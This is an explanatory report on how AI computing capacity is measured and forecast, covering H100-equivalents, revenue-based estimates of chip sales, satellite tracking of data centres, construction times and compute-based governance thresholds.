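# The growth of computing capacity as an indicator of how fast frontier AI can be produced

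## What is being measured, and why governments watch it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence train and run their models on very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. The largest data centres now approach a gigawatt of power capacity, enough for roughly a million American homes, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. The industry calls these computing resources *compute*, a word that can mean either computing work or the capacity to do it. Switching between the two meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

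Governments and forecasters use the growth of computing capacity to judge how soon stronger AI could appear, because outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI company but can watch a data centre go up and read a chipmaker's quarterly accounts. In practice, they try to estimate how soon a company or country could train a model of a given size, measured by the amount of arithmetic used in training, based on the chips it has and those it can add.

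### Operations, chips and the H100-equivalent

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, and training or running it takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing this arithmetic in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the main families include Nvidia's GPUs (named after the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

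One arithmetic step of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, just as distance is measured in kilometres and speed in kilometres per hour. The abbreviation "FLOPS" can stand for either, so it helps to check first whether a figure is per second.

Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip, rather than simply counting them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 teraFLOP per second (about 2 × 10^15 operations). Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 teraFLOP per second, so it counts as about 0.66 of an H100. "8-bit" refers to how precisely the chip stores each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, so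 a chip doing 16-bit arithmetic runs at about half its 8-bit rating.

With these units the size of a possible training run is a multiplication:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × rated speed (FLOP per second) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that turns into useful work. If it is 35%, a figure chosen only for illustration, 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days perform about 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is close to the largest training run on Epoch AI's public list, which produced xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in the same 90 days would take about 186,000 H100-equivalents, or twice that if the developer trains in 16-bit. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more, so this rough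 estimate is about the right size.

How soon an actor could finish also depends on how fast it adds computing capacity. On the same assumptions, an actor with 20,000 H100-equivalents and no way to get more would need over two years for that run. If it could add 20,000 every month, it would have enough for a three-month run after a little more than eight months, and would finish within a year.

### Training, experiments and inference

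A company can rarely give all its chips to one training run, because other work competes for them. Training has two stages. The model first learns from a vast body of text (pretraining), then learns through reinforcement learning to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The company also needs chips for research experiments, the many smaller runs that help staff decide what is worth doing at full scale, and for inference, which means running the finished model for customers or inside the company.

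Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and training combined. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments. If 2025 followed the same pattern, the runs that produced OpenAI's released models took less than a quarter of its compute. A company can move chips from other uses to a training run, but customers and researchers lose them until the run ends. Josh You estimated that a 10^27 FLOP run in early 2025 would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which he told Transformer "would be pretty irresponsible".

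Outsiders mostly have to guess how AI companies divide their compute among different uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report this allocation, as one of three measures meant to let the public follow the pace of development.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% range: 1.25 to 2.2 million), but a table of chip owners would list almost none of them under OpenAI's name.

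### From chip factory to finished model

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and a few others design AI chips, and nearly all of them use one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. Huawei is the exception because American export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain. TSMC makes the processors with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, then joins the processors to high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and made mostly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers can expand, and Epoch AI thinks memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025.

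The chips then need a building and a power supply. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. The electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. Based on figures in Epoch AI's documentation, an H100 accounts for about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 145 megawatts before cooling. Large training runs also need fast networking, because thousands of chips work on the same model and have to keep exchanging results. Developers therefore want the chips close together on high-speed links, and a hundred thousand chips scattered over a country are less useful for training than the same number on one site.

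The training run can then start, and it takes months. Transformer reports that leaked data examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest GPT-4's run used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips (the generation before the H100) for 90 to 100 days. The run produces a file of numbers that anyone who obtains it can copy.

### Why compute became the input to track

That last fact is much of the reason policymakers look at the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) made the first full case for doing so, though it credits Hwang (2018) with pointing to the idea. Developers need data, algorithms and compute to make AI, and skilled people to put these together. The paper compares the inputs and argues that compute is by far the easiest to govern, for four reasons.

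Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. Neither is true of algorithms, and the paper cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is also quantifiable, since one can count chips and look up their speeds, whereas nobody has a good unit for research talent. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated in very few firms.

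Some of these grounds have held up better than others. If anything, the largest sites have become easier to detect, since they now draw many times the "up to dozens of megawatts" that the paper described. TSMC and ASML hold the same positions as when the paper was published. Excludability looks weaker, because Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls. The width of that range is also a problem for quantifiability. Sastry and colleagues foresaw several of the difficulties: an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, satellite images do not reveal which model a building is training, and developers may learn to spread a training run over many smaller sites.

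Growth in compute matters mainly because compute affects what AI can do. For this link, the paper also relies on scaling laws, the regularities by which a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. It concludes that a government can use public information about who has how much compute to estimate which actors could build the most capable systems, now and some years ahead. The paper describes this method as coarse-grained and insufficient on its own.

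Governments have already based policy on compute. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to report large computing clusters, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that such a threshold works as a first filter to pick out models that deserve notification and closer testing, though few people defend it as a measure of danger.

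### How fast training runs have grown

As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the compute developers put into frontier language models, meaning the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000 times. The trend is older than language models. Sastry and colleagues cite a doubling roughly every six months for notable AI systems since about 2010, a 350-million-fold increase in 13 years.

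*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in computing power used for frontier training runs to using more chips, 27% to faster chips and 33% to longer runs. The last share may be a poor guide to future growth, because developers cannot keep lengthening their runs indefinitely. The computing power that chip suppliers sell each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than the growth in frontier runs. This difference can continue only while frontier runs use a rising share of the total computing power.

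The fivefold figure is also less reliable for the present than for the past. Developers have mostly stopped disclosing how much compute they use, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. In one of the few firm disclosures since then, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP and that outside estimates have typically been too high. Those models, some of which were the best available at the time, used less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4.

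### Four quantities that people confuse

News reports and policy papers often treat several different numbers as "AI capacity".

*Capacity announced* is planned capacity that nobody can train a model on yet. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion data centre will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and OpenAI has forecast that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025.

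*Capacity installed* is the stock of chips that exist, or that one owner holds, at a given moment. By the end of 2025, suppliers had sold a total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Buyers need time to get chips running, so Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation by then if the delay was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two.

*Capacity added per period* is a flow into that stock. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the standard public series, which records sales by quarter. The series does not record when buyers switch the chips on or subtract chips that owners have retired.

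*Computation performed* is the total work that chips do, measured in FLOP rather than FLOP per second. It depends on how long the chips run and how well the developer uses them, so two actors with equal stocks can perform very different amounts. At their rated speed, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could do about 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP in a year, roughly 2,500 times the amount used to train Grok 4. The world's total stock is therefore a poor guide to the largest model anyone can train, which depends on how much of that stock one developer can bring together on connected sites and spare from other work.

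To estimate when an actor could finish a training run of a given size, an analyst starts with the number of chips added each quarter, then considers when data centres will be ready for them, and then discounts announced plans to the capacity that actually operates. The analyst adds this new capacity to the existing stock, keeping quarterly additions separate from totals. The result can be used to estimate when the run could finish and to consider what it would imply about capability. Judgements about how close a rival is, and limits or warning times that governments set in terms of compute, depend on every one of these steps.

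## Counting the chips added each quarter

Chip designers publish their revenue every quarter but rarely say how many AI chips they sold, so analysts estimate the number from revenue. The most complete public set of estimates is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database covering Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the smaller Chinese designer Cambricon. The designers it leaves out probably account for less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

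### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Nvidia sells the most AI chips and discloses the most about them, so it is the easiest case to follow. It divides its data centre revenue into networking and compute, and nearly all the compute revenue comes from AI chips and the servers around them. According to Epoch AI, compute brought in $111.0 billion in the three fiscal quarters to October 2025, an average of $37 billion a quarter. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end a month later than calendar quarters, so the method reassigns sales to calendar quarters by assuming a steady rate within each fiscal quarter.

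The next step is to split the revenue by chip model. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives describe the mix on earnings calls. In the quarter to October 2025, for example, the B300 brought in about two-thirds of the revenue from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the slightly older B200 brought in most of the rest. Dividing each model's revenue by its average price gives the number of chips, and multiplying that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives H100-equivalents.

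The table applies these steps to July–September 2025, using data Epoch AI published in January 2026. The revenue figures are approximate because they are the estimated number of chips multiplied by a typical price.

| Nvidia chip | Revenue | Typical price | Chips sold | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 (1,164,000–1,612,000) |
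| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 (752,000–1,021,000) |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1 | 127,000 (104,000–155,000) |
| H20 (reduced version for China) | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 (2,000–3,000) |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,000 | | about 2.37 million |

If every row were wrong in the same direction, the total could range from about 2.0 to 2.8 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from prices. Epoch AI puts the B300's price between $38,000 and $49,000, so $23.3 billion would buy between 475,000 and 612,000 chips. Mistakes about the mix of chips matter less, because money spent on any of them buys computing power. Moving $1 billion of revenue from the B300 to the H100 would lower the quarter's total by less than 1%.

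Outsiders have been able to check the result once, against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In late 2025 he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October. The revenue model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. In H100-equivalents, the overestimate and the underestimate partly cancel, and the model's total is 7 or 8% below Huang's, which is a good result for a method that takes its prices from press reports.

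The evidence for other designers is weaker. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which reports its total AI chip revenue but not how much comes from Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent around $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. It estimates the price of each TPU from the cost of its parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. A TPU v7 costs roughly $5,000 to make, and Broadcom's margin is about 60% of the selling price, so Google pays around $12,000. Because every input is uncertain, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, and reports the middle 90% of the results.

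Such a range covers only the uncertainties the analyst thought to include, and Amazon's Trainium2 shows how large the remaining error can be. In January 2026 Epoch AI listed 2.5 million of these chips in its data and noted that it was relatively confident of more than 2 million. It based the estimate on satellite images of two large data centres and assumptions about their share of Amazon's fleet. A month later Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. The correction removed only about 4% of the world total, but the error would have badly misled anyone studying Amazon or Anthropic, the main user of the chips. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ even more, from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis).

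### Why the growth estimate fell

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, or doubled every seven months. In October it put growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In a two-year forecast, quarterly additions grow about 11-fold at the first rate and about 6-fold at the second.

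Both estimates fit a trend line to the H100-equivalents sold each quarter, although the January page describes its result as growth in "total available computing capacity". They differ mainly in the period covered. The January estimate fits one line to all sales since 2022, including the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT and the launch of the H100, while the October estimate separates that rush from what came after.

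The slowdown was already visible in the January data. Nvidia and Google chips sold in the first quarter of 2023 add up to about 117,000 H100-equivalents. A year later the figure is 693,000, 5.9 times as much. By the third quarter of 2025 it is 3.17 million, a growth rate of about 2.8-fold a year over those 18 months. Wider coverage also raised the January growth rate a little, because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data only in 2024 and supply about 25% of the computing power in their first quarter.

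The October figure lies outside the January range because the range allowed only for scatter around a single steady trend, and the trend was not steady. The 2.5-fold rate is the better starting point for a forecast from late 2026. It also fits a separate comparison of whole years by Epoch AI, in which additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024.

Epoch AI sees some signs that growth slowed further during 2026, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The computing power sold in a quarter is the money spent multiplied by performance per dollar, which rises unevenly. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while the H100 and H200 dominated sales, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

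The same data show how much a new generation of chips contributes. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips, 1.6 times as much as a year earlier, and got 1.8 times the performance per dollar, so the total performance they bought rose 2.8-fold. If they had spent the same money on the previous year's mix of chips, the increase would have been only 1.6-fold, and a trend fitted to those quarters would have looked like a sharp slowdown even though spending was still growing fast.

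Mid-2026 was one such lull. Nvidia has since begun shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but had booked no Rubin revenue by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. If additions are still growing 2.5-fold or less after several quarters of large Rubin sales, a lull will no longer explain that growth rate.

### What Broadcom and customs records add

Google's chips have already made such a jump. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more chips than in the second quarter but twice the computing power, because the mix shifted towards more powerful models. Their total computing power, 2 million H100-equivalents, is close to what Nvidia sold a year earlier, in the quarter used in the worked example.

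Google's figure doubled in three months but rose only about 2.5-fold over the year, almost exactly the global rate. The starting point for the yearly increase is the January data's figure of about 800,000 H100-equivalents for Google's chips in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly figures for one designer are a poor basis for a growth rate, particularly for TPUs, because Google tends to switch production quickly from one model to the next.

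Broadcom's accounts allow a rough check on the number of chips. Its AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the earnings call. If 65% of this came from custom processors, as in 2025, and Google's designs made up 78% of that share, as the bank HSBC forecast for 2026, then Google's designs brought in about $8.5 billion. At $12,000 each, that is about 700,000 TPUs. This is reasonably close to 800,000, but the two figures are not independent because both start from Broadcom's revenue.

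Customs records show the value of goods crossing a country's borders. Epoch AI combines these records with data on domestic production, mainly to estimate how the world's chips are divided between countries. The records give values rather than chip models, so the analyst still has to assume a price. Customs categories also mix AI servers with ordinary ones.

Trade records are most useful when two countries report different figures for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the gap as consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country and the two countries attributing them differently. At a typical listed price of about $35,000 for each H100 in a complete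 server, $3.2 billion would buy about 90,000 chips. That would be well below the low end of the estimates for all smuggling into China, so if those estimates are right, this route can account for only part of the total.

Smuggling does not change the world total. Nvidia recorded the revenue when it first sold the chips, so they are already counted, but under the wrong country.

### How the unit changes the answer

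H100-equivalents are based on a chip's rated 8-bit speed, which is a fairly good measure of capacity for training large models but a poor measure of how many AI agents the world's chips can run. An agent is a model that carries out a long task, such as writing software, in many steps. At each step the chip has to reread a long record of the work so far, so the size and speed of its memory often limit it before its arithmetic speed does.

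Epoch AI built an Inference Performance Index to measure how well chips can run agents. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the total capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations and 4.6-fold in ability to run agents (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

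Most of the difference comes from Blackwell chips. On the index, a GB300 (a B300 sold as part of a larger Nvidia system) has eight times the capacity of an H200, although it is only about 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. Blackwell chips therefore make up 73% of the world's capacity for agents, compared with 50% of its 8-bit capacity.

The index is calculated from chip specifications, and actual performance can be lower. In a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. The growth figure would still hold if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but one test on one chip cannot show whether they do.

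A benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis gives a larger difference. It replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve while meeting service-quality targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of about 41. The same pair of chips can therefore differ by a factor of 2.5, 8 or 41, depending on the test. The service targets probably explain part of the largest figure, because a chip that can only just meet them serves very few agents.

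Eight-bit operations remain the better unit for estimating the date of a training run, and 2.6-fold is the better growth figure. The agent figure is more useful for estimating how much work AI could do once developers have trained a model. The distinction is somewhat less clear with reinforcement learning, because the model generates many attempts during training, which is the same kind of work as inference.

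The 4.6-fold rate is also unlikely to last. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* notes that the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and a total cannot keep growing faster than the additions to it. The next step in hardware also looks smaller, since the gain per chip from the GB300 to the Rubin generation is about 2.2-fold by the same index.

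### Wafers, packaging and memory

Epoch AI tracks how much chip designers use of three inputs to see how close they are to their suppliers' limits. The inputs are TSMC's 3 and 5 nanometre-class logic wafers (the silicon discs on which it makes the processors), TSMC's advanced packaging (CoWoS), and high-bandwidth memory.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents understates the growth in memory needs. A B300 and a B200 count as the same number of H100-equivalents, but the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory. In the quarter used as an example, that extra memory alone came to about 54 million gigabytes, as much as 680,000 H100s contain. A memory shortage can therefore slow chip additions even when TSMC has spare processors.

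Opinions differ on which limit will matter most. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel named logic, memory and power as the three bottlenecks in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He predicted a severe memory shortage and thought ASML's lithography machines would be the main constraint by 2030, but he did not expect American power supply to be a problem. He also said Nvidia had reserved TSMC's capacity early and Google was being squeezed. The computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped then doubled between the second and third quarters, so the squeeze did not prevent a large increase, though it may have made it smaller or later than Google wanted.

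Component supply provides another check on sales estimates. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* (2026) converts chip sales into the wafers, packaging and memory they require and compares these amounts with global supply. If the chips would need more packaging than TSMC can provide, the sales estimate is too high.

This kind of evidence would have helped in counting Trainium2 chips. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million of them that year. With the roughly 300,000 from 2024, the total is 1.4 million, the figure Amazon disclosed a year later. One success does not prove the method, but packaging happens months before delivery, so the allocations also give earlier warning than revenue does.

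### Errors to look for

A reader checking someone else's figure will most often meet the following mistakes.

- Counting one chip twice. Huang's slide on Blackwell sales showed 6 million GPUs rather than 3 million, because Nvidia now counts the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately. Adding up revenue at different stages has a similar effect. Dell and Supermicro build servers around Nvidia's chips, so their sales include chips that Nvidia has already reported. Resale can also put one chip into the figures twice if the analyst counts transactions.

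- Treating the number of chips as computing power. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, apply a nine-month doubling to the world's 20 million AI chips and arrive at about 200 million by the end of 2028. Computing power grows much faster than the number of chips. In the 18 months to the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's quarterly sales rose by half in chips and about fourfold in H100-equivalents.

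- Reading growth in sales as growth in the total. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports from Stanford University's AI Index 2026 that global capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The total is a stock, but the growth rate matches the January estimate, which describes quarterly sales.

- Including an unfinished quarter. The January data run only to 26 October 2025 for Nvidia, so its sales appear to fall by 70% in the fourth quarter.

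- Using capital spending as a measure of chips added this year. In the interview with Patel, the host observed that the $600 billion which Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft were expected to spend in 2026 would rent nearly 50 gigawatts of computing for a year. They were plainly not adding that much, and part of the money was paying for capacity that would arrive later.

- Ignoring retirements. While additions grow this fast the error is small, because recent chips dominate the total, but it would matter more if growth slowed.

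- Assuming that chips sold are chips at work. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, and some of these wait for a building or a power connection. A quarter's sales therefore show the computing power on its way to data centres, and the date when developers can use it depends on how soon those data centres are ready.

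## Timing the data centres that house them

Large data centres usually take a year or more to build. Much of the work is visible from above, so outsiders can often follow it better than they can follow chip deliveries.

### From satellite images to power and chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute finds and measures the sites in its public tracker. Researchers usually begin with a company announcement, a news story or a social media post that names a town or county. They then search satellite images of the area for cleared land and large new buildings. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, its rows of diesel backup generators, and the substation that connects it to the grid. Free, low-resolution images, available roughly every three days, are good enough to show when land was cleared and roofs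 were built. Counting fans requires commercial images that show details of 30 centimetres or less.

Cooling equipment is useful evidence because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. The researchers estimate the capacity of one cooling unit from its type, its size and its number of fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate the power available to the computing equipment, or IT power:

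IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Multiplying a data centre's IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for other owners, gives an estimate of its total power. The increase allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. News reports may give either IT power or total power, so it is worth checking which one. At Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas that OpenAI uses, each building has 103 megawatts of IT power but about 147 megawatts of total power.

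The cooling method can be very accurate. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

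Permits show what a developer plans to build. An air-quality permit lists the number and size of the backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although this is less true of the largest sites. If the developer wants to generate its own electricity with gas turbines, the permit covers those too. The energy research firm Cleanview uses these permits to identify turbine models that press releases leave out, then checks satellite images to see whether construction has started. Utilities and grid operators publish some requests and agreements for large new connections. These show how much power a developer hopes to draw, though that much may not be available to it for years.

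Company statements are the best source for the number of chips. If a company hasn't stated the number, the researchers divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and other computing equipment. They infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* combines evidence from an image and a company filing to estimate the capacity of a data centre that xAI, now SpaceXAI, built in Memphis. The image, from September 2025, showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing later described a first cluster of about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 239 megawatts. Each processor is equivalent to 2.53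 H100s, so the cluster had about 278,000 H100-equivalents. A power estimate based on the chillers alone would have been about 16% too low, but it could have been made a month before the cluster started work.

It is harder to see when the chips inside a building start running. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes they start 150 days after builders finish the roof, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. A building can also look complete before it is in full use. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of Abilene's eight buildings were operating. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips there, announced that 200 megawatts were running, enough for only two buildings. The other two probably opened in late May, according to the dated log in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The estimate was only a month or two early, but during that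 time it was twice the true capacity.

### What the tracker misses

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the tracker covered 44% of global AI computing capacity in September 2026, across 86 sites. The estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. These percentages compare capacity at the tracked sites with estimated chip sales, so errors in either number affect them.

The tracker's coverage has also grown quickly. It started in late 2025 with about 15% of the world's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and by the end of March 2026 Epoch AI put the figure at 26%. Growth in the total tracked capacity between two dates therefore comes partly from researchers finding more sites.

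A second tracker gives a similar total. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the International Energy Agency uses satellite images to follow 93 large AI sites, whose capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years. In late November, Epoch AI's list had 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. The two lists probably overlap a lot, so their agreement is weak evidence that they haven't missed many sites. SemiAnalysis also has a tracker but sells the results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

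Much of the missing capacity is probably in sites under 100 megawatts, in facilities that opened before 2024, and outside the United States. These gaps affect estimates of total capacity more than estimates of the largest possible training run, because the researchers look for the biggest sites first. Even so, they think they have probably missed at least one site that was once the world's largest. The method works least well when an owner wants to hide a site, since most searches start from public information.

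The tracker may also list the wrong user for a data centre it has correctly identified. Cloud companies and AI developers often keep their rental agreements secret, and a site's user can change after it opens. xAI built Colossus 1, its first large data centre in Memphis, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of its capacity.

### The largest single sites

Developers prefer to train a model on chips that are close together, so the largest single site is a useful guide to the largest practical training run. The sites below are some of the record holders since 2024, in order of computing capacity.

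| Date | Largest known site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this record doubles about every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. The estimate is based on only ten observations. When the researchers randomly varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. The record for IT power has grown more slowly, from 237 megawatts in August 2024 to about 950 in mid-2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it doubles every ten months.

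Computation per watt grows by the ratio of the two rates. Computation that doubles every seven months grows 2^(12/7), or about 3.3-fold, a year, while power that doubles every ten months grows 2^(12/10), or about 2.3-fold. Each watt at the largest sites therefore supports roughly 1.4 times (3.3 / 2.3) as much computation as it did a year earlier.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives almost the same figure, an improvement of roughly 40% a year in the energy efficiency of AI hardware. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because for most sites Epoch AI calculates computing capacity from power and chip efficiency. The two Colossus sites allow a better check because their owner disclosed the types and numbers of chips. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt in September 2024 and Colossus 2 had about 1,175 in June 2026, an improvement of about 30% a year.

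An analyst who watches only power will underestimate the growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI projects that another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 1.7 times Abilene's power but 4.2 times its computing capacity, because its chips will be newer. Chip differences also affect how sites rank, so New Carlisle has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 megawatts against 824) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000).

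The record for the largest site will probably not rise smoothly. In June Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several very large projects should bring the record back to its trend. Colossus 2 has since grown from 1.1 million to nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, although its log in August showed no increase before February 2027. Fast or slow growth at a single site over a few months is a poor guide to the trend.

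### How long construction takes

Published build times range from four months to several years, partly because people choose different start and end points. xAI says it built Colossus 1 in 122 days. The investment firm BOND takes this to mean the time up to the first computing job, on 30 August 2024, which puts the start at about 30 April. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* has work starting on 24 April and 100,000 H100s online by 2 September, or 131 days, so xAI's figure is about right. But xAI converted an old Electrolux factory instead of putting up a new building.

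*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, provides the best comparison between countries for new projects. It estimates the time to power, from a project's approval to its first running chips, for a typical 100-megawatt AI data centre in each country. The table lists its US estimate alongside the times for particular sites.

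| Project | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Work begins in an existing factory | First computing job | 122 days |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | Land clearing beside an existing building | 110,000 chips running | Just under 8 months |
| Stargate Abilene, first phase | Start of the project | Power switched on | 13 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Building 1 | Land clearing | Whole building operating | 16 months |
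| Typical 100-megawatt site in the United States | Approval | First running chips | 24 months |

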